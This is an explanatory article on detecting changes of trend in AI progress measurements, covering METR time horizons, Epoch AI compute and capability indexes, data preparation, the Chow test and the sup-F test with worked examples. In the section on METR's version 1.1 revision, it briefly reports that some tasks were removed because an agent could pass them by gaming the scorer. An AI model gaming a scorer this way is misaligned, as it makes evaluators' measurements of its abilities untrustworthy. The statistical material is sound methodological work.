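# Detecting changes of trend in AI progress data and fitting trends to separate eras

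## What a change of trend is and what it does to a forecast

Trend-break analysis uses statistics to determine whether the growth of a quantity changed and, if so, when. It matters for artificial intelligence because many forecasts of AI progress are made by plotting past measurements on a logarithmic vertical axis, drawing a straight line through them and extending it. Such a forecast depends almost entirely on the line's slope, which depends on which measurements are included. If progress sped up a year ago, a line fitted to the last five years of data is too shallow. If it did not, a line fitted to the last year alone uses only a few points and could be much too steep or much too shallow.

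A breakpoint, or break, is a date when the level or slope of a trend changes. The stretch of data between two breakpoints is an era, or segment, and each era has its own trend line.

### Three measures of AI progress

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications). The research organisation Epoch AI maintains a public dataset of training compute figures, which cover only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) explains that this is because researchers seldom publish how much compute they used in earlier experiments. Often they do not publish the figure for the final run either, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main ways to reconstruct it. One is to count operations from the model's design, which gives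 about 6 × parameters × training examples × passes over the data for a typical language model. The other is to multiply chip-time by the chip's peak speed and by the share of that speed reached in training. The second method gives about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP for ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, based on 2,500 chip-days at 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed 30% utilisation.

The time horizon measures what an AI agent can do by how long tasks take humans. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, produces it and describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled professionals attempt a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of their successful attempts. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. AI agents then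 attempt the same tasks. For each agent, METR fits an S-shaped curve giving the probability of success at each task length, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which that probability is 50%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the example of GPT-4, an OpenAI model with an estimated horizon of 4 minutes, which means it succeeds about half the time on a task that takes a software engineer 4 minutes. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent itself runs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take humans far longer, as well as more open-ended ones.

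The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single scale of general capability that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models; Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number at 41. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Epoch AI wrote with researchers at Google DeepMind, and it resembles the statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which governs how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

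expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% on it, and one with an ECI of 150 should score 72%. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

Neither the time horizon nor the ECI uses a model's release date as an input. Nguyen and Fithian stress that dates come in only when someone plots the time horizon estimates, so the exponential growth on METR's chart is an empirical pattern, not a product of the fitting. The same is true of a bend in either the time horizon chart or the ECI chart.

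### Why exponential growth makes a straight line

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every six months runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 over three years. On an ordinary chart, the early readings look almost flat and the last two rise steeply, which looks like an acceleration even though the growth rate never changed. A logarithmic axis spaces readings by their ratios, so the same series forms a straight line. In base-2 logarithms it becomes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, where each unit is one doubling.

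In symbols, a quantity y that starts at y₀ and doubles every d months follows y = y₀ × 2^(t/d). Taking base-2 logarithms of both sides gives

log₂ y = log₂ y₀ + t/d

which is the equation of a line with slope 1/d. The doubling time is therefore one divided by the slope, and two doublings a year means a doubling time of six months. Many charts count in powers of ten instead. One power of ten is 3.32 doublings, so tenfold growth per year corresponds to a doubling time of 12/3.32, or 3.6 months.

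Doubling time is the reciprocal of the trend's slope, so it can make a change in speed look smaller than it is. A three-month fall in doubling time, from seven months to four, raises the slope from 1.71 doublings a year to 3, an increase of 75%.

The ECI needs no logarithm because its scale is already linear. According to Epoch AI, a gain from 100 to 110 is in theory as impressive as one from 140 to 150. An ECI trend therefore has a slope in points per year rather than a doubling time. The units are arbitrary, so the size of the slope means nothing in isolation, but a change in the slope indicates faster or slower progress. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

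### Fitting a line to noisy readings

Real measurements scatter around their trend. Suppose a quantity doubles every period, so four readings should be 1, 2, 4 and 8, but measurement error makes them 1, 4, 2 and 8. Counted in doublings from the first reading, they are 0, 2, 1 and 3.

Least squares is the usual way to draw a line through such points. It picks the line with the smallest residual sum of squares (RSS), which is the sum of the squared vertical gaps, or residuals, between the points and the line. Here the true line, which rises by 1 per period, leaves residuals of 0, 1, −1 and 0, for an RSS of 2. The least-squares line starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.8 per period, for an RSS of 1.8. Noise alone therefore makes the estimated doubling time 1.25 periods instead of the true 1.

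On this scale, a reading with a residual of 1 is double the line's value, and one with a residual of −1 is half. Errors of that size are common in compute data. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of a factor of 3 (1.6 doublings) either way for estimates it labels "Confident", and a factor of 31 (about 5 doublings) for those it labels "Speculative".

### Four shapes a trend can take

Noise aside, a series that has grown a great deal may have followed one steady line or a more complicated path. The table gives seven noise-free readings, in doublings, for each of four shapes. It also shows the result of fitting one line to all seven readings and extending it two periods past the last.

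| Shape | Readings, in doublings | Slope of the single line | RSS | Single line, two periods on | True value, two periods on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady line | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1.00 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Level shift | 0, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1.43 | 1.71 | 11.3 | 10 |
| Kink | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1.50 | 1.86 | 11.4 | 13 |
| Smooth upward curvature | 0, 0.875, 2, 3.375, 5, 6.875, 9 | 1.50 | 1.31 | 11.4 | 14 |

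A level shift is a one-off jump that leaves the slope unchanged. In the table, the quantity doubles once per period, with two extra doublings between the third and fourth readings (raw values 1, 2, 4, 32, 64, 128, 256). A single line fitted to all the readings spreads the jump across them as steady growth. That extra growth will not recur, so the line's forecast is 2.4 times too high.

A kink is a change of slope without a jump, so the lines before and after it meet. The series 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128, 512 doubles once per period up to the fourth reading and twice per period afterwards. A single line fitted to all seven readings has a slope halfway between the old rate and the new one, and its forecast is about a third of the true value. Some breaks combine a jump with a change of slope.

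A smooth upward curve has no breakpoint, because the growth rate rises a little every period, here by a quarter of a doubling. The single line's forecast is about a sixth of the true value, a larger error than in any other row.

The three lower rows have nearly the same fitted slope and single-line forecast, but their true values two periods later range from 10 to 14 doublings, a 16-fold spread. The RSS shows that a straight line describes all three poorly, but not which of the three shapes is right.

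Kinks and smooth curves are especially hard to tell apart. The two series in the table never differ by more than 0.375 doublings, or about 30%, which is well within the error of even a "Confident" compute estimate. But six periods after the last reading, the curve is 64 times higher than the kinked line. According to Epoch AI's summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper's method for detecting accelerations assumes a single breakpoint, but real accelerations might be more continuous.

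### What the slope does to a forecast

A quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold in two years (3.4 doublings), while one that doubles every four months grows 64-fold (six doublings). An agent with a time horizon of one hour today would therefore reach about 11 hours in two years on the slower trend and 64 hours on the faster one. The ratio between the two forecasts doubles every 9.3 months, so it is 2.4 after one year, 5.9 after two and 14.5 after three.

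The two rates also give different forecast dates. Growing from a time horizon of one hour to one of a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, requires 7.4 doublings. That takes four years and four months at the slower rate and two and a half years at the faster one. Which rate applies is unsettled, because *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the time horizon, reports that its trend may have accelerated since 2024.

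A forecaster who has to choose a slope can go wrong in two ways. One is to treat noise as a new era. If the forecaster splits the four noisy readings from earlier (0, 2, 1 and 3) in the middle, a line through each pair fits perfectly. The RSS falls from 1.8 to zero, but both lines have a slope of 2, twice the true rate. Extending the later line two periods past the last reading gives 128, when the true trend gives 32. The single line would have given about 20, which is much closer. The better fit isn't evidence of a break, because splitting a series can never raise the RSS. If one line really is best, both halves can use it. Any test for a break has to check whether the RSS fell by more than noise alone would explain.

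The opposite error is to fit a single trend across a real change. Suppose a quantity doubles every seven months for four years and then every four months for one year, with a reading every quarter and no noise. A single least-squares line through all 21 readings gives a doubling time of 6.4 months, because only four of the readings come from the last year. Extending that line predicts 13-fold growth over the next two years, while the new trend would give 64-fold. A partial adjustment can still be too small. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes slightly raising a time-horizon forecast because the recent trend might have been faster, and finding it much too conservative seven weeks later.

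## Preparing the series before any test

A break test works on a list of dates and values. Decisions made in compiling that list can create a false change of trend or hide a real one. They concern which models to include, whether the same instrument measured them all, and how accurate the latest readings are.

### Which models to include

A trend fitted to every model with a score depends on what developers decide to release. If they start releasing several small, cheap models alongside each large one, the fitted line flattens even though the best models improve as fast as before. Epoch AI and METR have usually used the frontier series instead, which contains only models that beat every earlier model when they came out.

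Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes four ways to prepare a series. "SOTA on release" (state of the art on release) is the frontier series. "Named releases" keeps the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whatever they scored, and leaves out minor variants. "Daily max" gives every calendar day the score of the best model available that day, so the series is flat between records. "Daily interpolated" also gives every day a value, but follows a straight line from each record to the next.

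The table applies all four to a series of six invented flagship models, released a quarter apart, whose true capability doubles from each model to the next. The measurements are exact, except that the quarter 1 model's is 1.5 doublings too high and the quarter 3 model's is half a doubling too low.

| Quarter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True capability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
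| Named releases | 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 5 |
| SOTA on release | 0 | 2.5 | – | – | 4 | 5 |
| Daily max | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Daily interpolated | 0 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 5 |

The named releases dip after quarter 1, a possible sign of a measurement problem. The dip doesn't appear in the frontier series, which drops the accurate reading from quarter 2 and keeps the one from quarter 1, the least accurate of the six. As a result, progress falsely appears to leap by 2.5 doublings in one quarter and then to slow to half a doubling a quarter for the next three.

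A series of named releases depends on someone's judgment of which variants are minor, and it omits records set by any other company. The daily modes add data points but no information. Three years of daily values make more than a thousand points, while METR's frontier series contained 17 models in its original version and 11 after a revision. A test that treated each day as an independent observation would find breaks almost anywhere. Epoch AI therefore checked the stability of its results by dropping one model at a time from the release-based series and blocks of 10% of the data from the daily ones. Its main conclusions held in all four modes.

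### Lucky records

Least squares and the usual break tests assume that errors average zero and that the error in one reading is unrelated to the error in the next. A frontier series violates both assumptions. Its values can never fall, so a reading that is too low tends to drop out, while one that is too high stays in and raises the value that later models must exceed.

Small differences decide which models qualify for a frontier series. In METR's original measurements, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 138 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the following month, had 122. Sonnet 4.5 therefore did not set a record, although the confidence intervals (68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5 and 59 to 252 for Sonnet 4.5) are nearly the same. When METR later ran Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks with different testing software, the result was 164 minutes. In a note on the limits of the measure, one of the time horizon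 paper's main authors at METR writes that it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the frontier or 10% or 20% above it.

The same note puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, which implies a standard deviation of about half a doubling. If two equally capable models have independent errors of that size, the higher reading will be 0.28 doublings too high on average. With ten such models, the highest will be 0.77 doublings too high on average. A constant bias would only move the line up. But if the number of models per year rises from two to ten, the best reading rises by half a doubling, or about 40%, without any progress. The effect on METR's chart is smaller, because every model attempts the same tasks and they share some of the error.

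The frontier data can also have gaps. METR doesn't have the capacity to test all of the most capable models, so it warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of them. In 2026, its list of recent models without a time-horizon estimate included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

### How release frequency imitates progress

More frequent releases can look like faster progress even when every measurement is exact. Suppose capability inside the laboratories doubles every six months. If they release one model a year, the best public model is six months old on average, so the daily max averages one doubling behind the laboratories. If they switch to a release every two months, the average lag falls to one month, or a sixth of a doubling. The daily max therefore gains 0.83 doublings, or 78%, on top of the steady trend. On a chart this looks like a level shift, or like an acceleration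 if releases become more frequent gradually.

Epoch AI's interpolated mode avoids the problem. In this example, straight lines between records lie exactly on the true trend at either release rate. But each interpolated value depends on the next record, so the method is better suited to studying the past than to watching for a break as it happens.

Each model in a release-based series is one point, so years with many releases affect the fitted line more than years with few. In METR's long-run trend, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are the only points before 2023. Epoch AI calculated its forecast errors both per release and on daily interpolated values, to keep periods with many releases from dominating.

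### When the instrument changes: Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1

METR released version 1.1 of its time horizon measurements in January 2026. It added 73 tasks to the original 170 and removed 15, for a total of 228. It also revised 53 tasks, changing only the definition of 27, only the human time of 13, and both for the other 13. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with tasks that had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, or that an agent could pass by gaming the scorer. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human timings for only five and estimated the rest. At the same time, METR switched from Vivaria, its in-house testing software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

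METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and some had been too far below the frontier to affect the trend. These are seven of the 14:

| Model | Version 1.0, minutes | Version 1.1, minutes | Change | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | −0.6 |
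| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | −1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% | +0.1 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | +0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | +0.1 |

Version 1.1 lowered the estimates for the oldest models and raised those for the newer ones, which makes the trend line steeper. GPT-5's time horizon was 16 times that of the November 2023 GPT-4 under version 1.0 and 59 times under version 1.1. Over the 21 months between the two models, this is an increase from 4.0 doublings to 5.9, so the doubling time fell from 5.2 months to 3.6, although neither model had changed.

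Between the two versions, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the trend since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the trend since 2024. The first change raises the slope by 26%, although METR describes it as 20% more rapid progress. Over two years, a doubling time of 165 days gives 21-fold growth, and one of 131 days gives 48-fold growth. Part of the difference may arise because the two versions cover slightly different sets of models.

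The new figure of 131 days lies within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This is weak reassurance, because the interval describes how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share 155 tasks.

METR attributes the shifts mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so follow a slightly different trend. The change of software mattered less. It lowered GPT-4o's time horizon on the old tasks from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and METR found that GPT-4o and o3 both scored significantly better under Vivaria. But when METR ran three models on the new suite with both programs, the time horizons differed by no more than three minutes.

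### Splicing old and new measurements

METR did not re-measure GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 for version 1.1, so its trend since 2019 combines 1.0 estimates for those three models with 1.1 estimates for later ones. The doubling time stayed at about 196 days. Revisions of around one doubling have little effect on a single line fitted across more than 12 doublings, from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5.

They matter much more to the shape of the series. Under version 1.0, the slope since 2023 was 18% steeper than the slope since 2019. In the spliced series it was 50% steeper, and METR notes that the points follow a straight line slightly less closely than before. Some of the extra bend could come from the join, because the two GPT-4 versions soon after it dropped by 0.6 and 1.2 doublings, while the three models before it kept their old values. If GPT-3.5 and its predecessors would also have scored lower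 on the new suite, the bend is partly an artefact. It is unlikely to be entirely an artefact, because doubling times were already shorter in the later periods under version 1.0.

Splicing works best when many models have scores on both instruments and the difference between their scores is constant, because an analyst can then subtract it. Here the difference ranges from −1.2 to +0.6 doublings and depends on the model's age, so subtracting an average would still leave the slope of the trend distorted. Looking for a break only among models with 1.1 scores is safer, but it excludes everything before 2023. The ECI series is also spliced, because Epoch AI extended it back to March 2022 with a GPT-3.5 score from an earlier analysis.

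### Measurement error near the ceiling

An error that multiplies every reading by the same factor moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic chart but doesn't change its slope, so the trend is more robust than the individual points. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in the human times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The analysis could not test whether METR's harder tasks went to stronger professionals, which could make the slope itself wrong.

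Errors that grow over the series are more dangerous, and benchmarks produce them as models approach the ceiling. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, few failures remain to show where its success curve crosses 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached this point in February 2026. Cotra reports that it solved 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, at least some of the time. Its estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

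The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, while the one for the March 2023 GPT-4 spans 2.1. Ordinary least squares weights the two readings equally, which matters because the latest points largely determine the recent slope. A common remedy is to weight each point by the inverse of its variance, which would give the Opus 4.6 reading roughly a third of the weight of the GPT-4 one.

Weighting cannot remove a bias, however, and several known biases push the latest readings upwards. METR (2026) explains that it had mistakenly left a penalty term in its curve fitting, which lowered the 50% time horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones, making the trend too steep. Removing the term in March reduced recent models' results by up to 20%. METR then tried other defensible choices on Opus 4.6. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate from 12 hours to just over seven,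 almost entirely because this removed a few machine learning tasks on which the model did well. Even counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success lowered the estimate from 12 hours to nine, because the curve no longer had to fit failures on easy tasks and became steeper.

Errors in the task lengths have a similar effect. METR calculates that 80% of its estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the true value. In noisy data the highest values are more likely to be too high than too low, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels. One rough correction would reduce the time horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though METR says the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Suppose a 30% bias built up during a year in which the measured time horizon doubled three times. The true gain would be 2.5 doublings, and the doubling time would be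 4.8 months instead of four.

METR found that reasonable alternative analyses generally give estimates within its confidence intervals, and it considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis. But most of the alternatives lower the recent estimates, so their effects may not cancel out. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings. A systematic error in their estimated lengths could make the acceleration in 2025 look larger or smaller than it was.

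The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking humans anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Time horizons could rise faster in the easier range even if models were improving steadily. METR's existing chart seems to avoid most of this distortion, since its estimates closely match Nguyen and Fithian's direct estimates of each model's ability. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks added later will follow the same scale.

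METR needed such tasks soon after the January revision. In a February progress report, METR (2026) called even the expanded suite nearly saturated. On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, none of which takes longer than 30 hours. An analyst should treat a value above 16 hours as "at least 16 hours", not as an exact point.

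The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a human about a work week, which is longer than any task in version 1.1. A series that combines version 1.1 with the update therefore has another join close to its most recent points, where a forecaster would look for a new break.

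### A checklist before testing

- Fix the rule for including models before looking at the chart, and repeat the test on a series that does not select models by score.
- Count the models in each year. If the suspected break coincides with a rise in releases, try the interpolated series.
- Record which version of the instrument produced each value, and compare the suspected break with the dates of revisions.
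- Before splicing, check how models with scores on both versions moved. If the shift depends on a model's age, keep the versions apart.
- Attach an error range to each point, and treat values beyond the instrument's stated limit as lower bounds.
- Run the test again without the last one or two points.

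## Testing for one break, at a known or an unknown date

The Chow test checks whether splitting a series at a date fixed in advance lowers the RSS by more than noise would explain. The sup-F test does the same for a date found by searching the data, and it requires a larger drop in RSS to conclude that there is a break.

### The Chow test

*Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions* (Chow, 1960) shows how to test whether additional observations belong to the same regression as earlier ones. For a trend, the null hypothesis is that one line describes both eras, and the alternative is that the level, the slope or both changed at the chosen date.

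The analyst fits one line to all n readings, then fits separate lines to the readings before and after the date and adds up their two RSS values. The test statistic is

F = ((RSS of one line − RSS of two lines) / k) / (RSS of two lines / (n − 2k))

Here k is the number of parameters in each line, which is 2 for a straight line (a starting level and a slope). The top of the fraction is the improvement in fit per extra parameter. The bottom estimates the variance of the noise from the scatter that remains around the two lines. It divides by n − 2k rather than n because the two lines' four parameters were estimated from the same n readings. If there is no break, the top and bottom both estimate the variance of the noise and F tends to be close to 1, while a real break makes the top larger.

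The 5% threshold is the value that F exceeds only 5% of the time when there is no break. According to *Lectures on Structural Change* (Zivot, 2003), F then follows a standard distribution that depends only on k and n − 2k. For straight lines, the threshold is 4.26 with 13 readings and 3.04 with 200. With four readings, n − 2k is zero and the test is impossible, because two lines leave no scatter to estimate the noise from.

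These thresholds assume that the errors are independent, have the same variance in both eras and, in a small sample, follow a normal distribution. They also assume that the analyst chose the break date without looking at the data. AI progress series fit none of these assumptions well.

### An example with 13 frontier models

The 13 models below all set records in Epoch AI's table of METR's version 1.0 time horizons. The data end in November 2025, so the example shows how the tests work, not whether the trend has changed as of today. The last three columns give the result of starting a new era with the model in that row. Slopes are in doublings per year.

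| Model | Released | Minutes | Slope before | Slope after | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 5 Nov 2019 | 0.04 | – | – | – |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 0.15 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 5.36 | 3.40 | 2.12 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 Nov 2023 | 8.56 | 2.02 | 2.42 | 4.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 18.68 | 1.90 | 2.64 | 4.9 |
| o1-preview | 12 Sep 2024 | 22.22 | 1.86 | 2.72 | 4.6 |
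| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 22 Oct 2024 | 29.58 | 1.83 | 2.65 | 4.1 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 39.21 | 1.83 | 2.59 | 4.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 56.09 | 1.83 | 2.45 | 4.3 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 91.27 | 1.85 | 2.11 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 137.32 | 1.88 | 2.34 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 Nov 2025 | 161.75 | 1.90 | 61.1 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 288.90 | – | – | – |

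Consider a break in January 2024, which puts four models in the earlier era and nine in the later one. A single line through the base-2 logarithms of all 13 time horizons rises by 1.94 doublings a year, a doubling time of 6.2 months, with an RSS of 2.071. Separate lines rise by 1.90 and 2.64 doublings a year, which are doubling times of 6.3 and 4.5 months, and their combined RSS is 0.996. Therefore

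F = ((2.071 − 0.996) / 2) / (0.996 / 9) = 4.86

This F is above the 5% threshold of 4.26, so an analyst who had chosen January 2024 in advance could reject the single line. If there were no break, noise would produce an F at least this large 3.7% of the time.

However, the two lines don't meet. In January 2024, the earlier line reaches 12.8 minutes, while the later one starts at 7.1. A frontier series cannot fall, so this drop is not believable, but the Chow test permits it because the test lets the level and the slope change separately. When Epoch AI searched for a break in METR's data, it required the two lines to meet, and it found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

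### Why the date has to come first

The example uses January 2024 only because that date gives the highest F in the table. No event gave a reason to choose it beforehand, so the 3.7% figure is misleading.

A date chosen because of a known event can have the same problem. Hansen (1992) gives the example of the 1974 oil shock, which economists associate with a slowdown in output in many countries. They know about the slowdown because they have seen the data, so an ordinary Chow test at 1974 is not a fair test of whether the shock mattered. *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses* (1992) reaches the same conclusion and treats the date as unknown. In *Searching for a Break in GNP*, Christiano (1992) examined a supposed break in the trend of US output after the Second World War. He found that the usual calculations overstated the evidence for a break because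 they did not account for how researchers had picked the date, and that the data did not justify abandoning a single trend.

For AI capabilities, a natural date to test is September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first public reasoning model. Starting a new era with o1-preview gives an F of 4.6, which is also above the ordinary threshold of 4.26. Someone who chose that date when the model came out, and tested no other, could use this threshold, but someone who chooses it now cannot, because they already know that rapid progress followed.

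Hansen notes that an analyst could instead pick an arbitrary date, such as the midpoint of the series. That keeps the threshold valid but can miss a break elsewhere. Zivot simulated 200 readings in which the slope tripled halfway through. F was 374 at the true date, but 11 a quarter of the way through the series and 18 at three quarters. That break was large enough to detect even at the wrong dates, but a modest one would not be.

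### The sup-F test

The alternative is to report the search and adjust for it. The analyst calculates F at every candidate date and keeps the largest value, called the sup-F statistic (from "supremum", the mathematical term for an upper limit). In the 13-model example it is 4.86. Hansen traces the idea to the economist Richard Quandt, who published it in the same year as Chow's test.

The largest of many F values is usually higher than the F value at a single date chosen in advance, even when there is no break. In another of Zivot's simulated series, which had no break, F was 0.1, 0.8 and 1.6 at the three fixed dates, but the search found a maximum of 2.9, just below the ordinary threshold of 3.04.

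Bernd Schips and Yngve Abrahamsen compared a single Chow test with a sequence of Chow tests in a simulation published in *Statistical Analysis and Forecasting of Economic Structural Change* (1989), edited by Hackl. They generated 100 series from each of four kinds of model, each series having 25 readings and a very small change after the 15th. The single test detected a change in 5 to 8 of every 100 series, and the sequence detected one in 21 to 27. The single test's rate was barely above its false-alarm rate of 5 in 100, so most of the sequence's extra detections probably came from searching across dates.

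The corrected threshold depends on more than the number of dates tested, because neighbouring dates give similar results. Moving a break by one model changes only one reading's era, so the F values in the table rise and fall together. Testing ten dates therefore carries a higher risk of a false positive than running one test, but a lower risk than running ten independent tests.

A deeper difficulty is that the date of a break has no meaning if there is no break. Statisticians call this the Davies problem, after Robert Davies. When the two eras have the same level and slope, every choice of date gives the same single line, so there is no true date for the estimate to approach as data accumulate. The search then picks the date where noise looks most like a change. Standard theory does not apply because it assumes that every quantity in the model has a true value under the null hypothesis. Davies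 (2002), in *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative*, extended his earlier results on such problems to linear models in which the size of the noise is unknown.

Quandt (1960) ran into this when he simulated his statistic. It did not follow the standard distribution, so he published a table of thresholds from the simulations instead. Lack of a general theory kept the test from wide use for three decades. Donald Andrews published one in 1993, and Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives more accurate thresholds from 100,000 simulations. His figures are for k × F. Divided by two for a straight line, the 5% thresholds in large samples are:

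| Dates searched | 5% threshold for F |
|---|---|
| The midpoint only | 3.0 |
| The middle 50% of the series | 5.4 |
| The middle 70% | 5.9 |
| The middle 90% | 6.4 |

Searching the middle 70% of the sample for a break nearly doubles the threshold, to 5.9. The sup-F of 4.86 is below that and below the 10% threshold of 5.0, so a value that looked like evidence of a break at a fixed date is not significant by the usual standard once the test accounts for the search.

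The search also gives little information about when a break happened. F is between 4.1 and 4.9 for every split from March 2023 to April 2025, so any date in that range explains the data about equally well. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, recommends plotting the RSS against the candidate date. A sharp V indicates a well-dated break. For US economic growth he found no clear minimum, which he considered consistent with a weak break or none. The variance of growth had a sharp minimum in 1983.

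### Trimming the ends

The table of thresholds leaves out dates near the start and end of the series, which is called trimming. Stata, a statistics program, trims 15% from each end by default. Its manual page for *estat sbsingle* attributes this choice to Andrews's recommendation for researchers with no better information.

The last two models in the example show why trimming is necessary. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 1.8 times its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out five days earlier. A line through those two points rises by 61 doublings a year, a doubling time of six days. Because the line passes through both points, it leaves no residuals, however noisy the estimates are. F is only 2.6 here, but in a longer search, eras this short have many chances to fit well by chance.

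According to *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample*, Andrews showed that without trimming, the usual statistics grow without limit as the sample gets larger, so no fixed threshold would work.

Fifteen percent of 13 models is about two, the minimum needed to draw a line. A more cautious analyst might require three or four on each side of the break. Epoch AI instead trimmed by date and considered 5,000 possible breaks between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates. Because models cluster in recent years, whether a late break is eligible can depend on whether the analyst trims by date or by number of models.

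The sup-F test cannot find a break in the period it leaves out. Hansen points out that the test has little power near the end of a series, which is the most important part for forecasting.

### How much one model can change the result

With so few readings, the result depends heavily on which models are in the series. The table shows the results of repeating the January 2024 test with small changes to the list of models.

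| Series | Models | F | Fixed-date 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 13 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| Without Claude Opus 4.5 | 12 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| With GPT-3.5 | 14 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| With Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 | 15 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| With all three additions | 16 | 3.4 | 3.9 |

Removing Claude Opus 4.5 halves F, and no other split of the remaining 12 models gives an F above 3.3. Claude Opus 4.5 also has the least certain time horizon of the recent models. Its confidence interval runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes, or 3.5 doublings, compared with 1.9 doublings for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR explains in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* that its tasks at the time included too few long ones to set a reliable upper limit. This greater uncertainty violates the assumption of equal variance at the end of the series, where a violation affects the test most.

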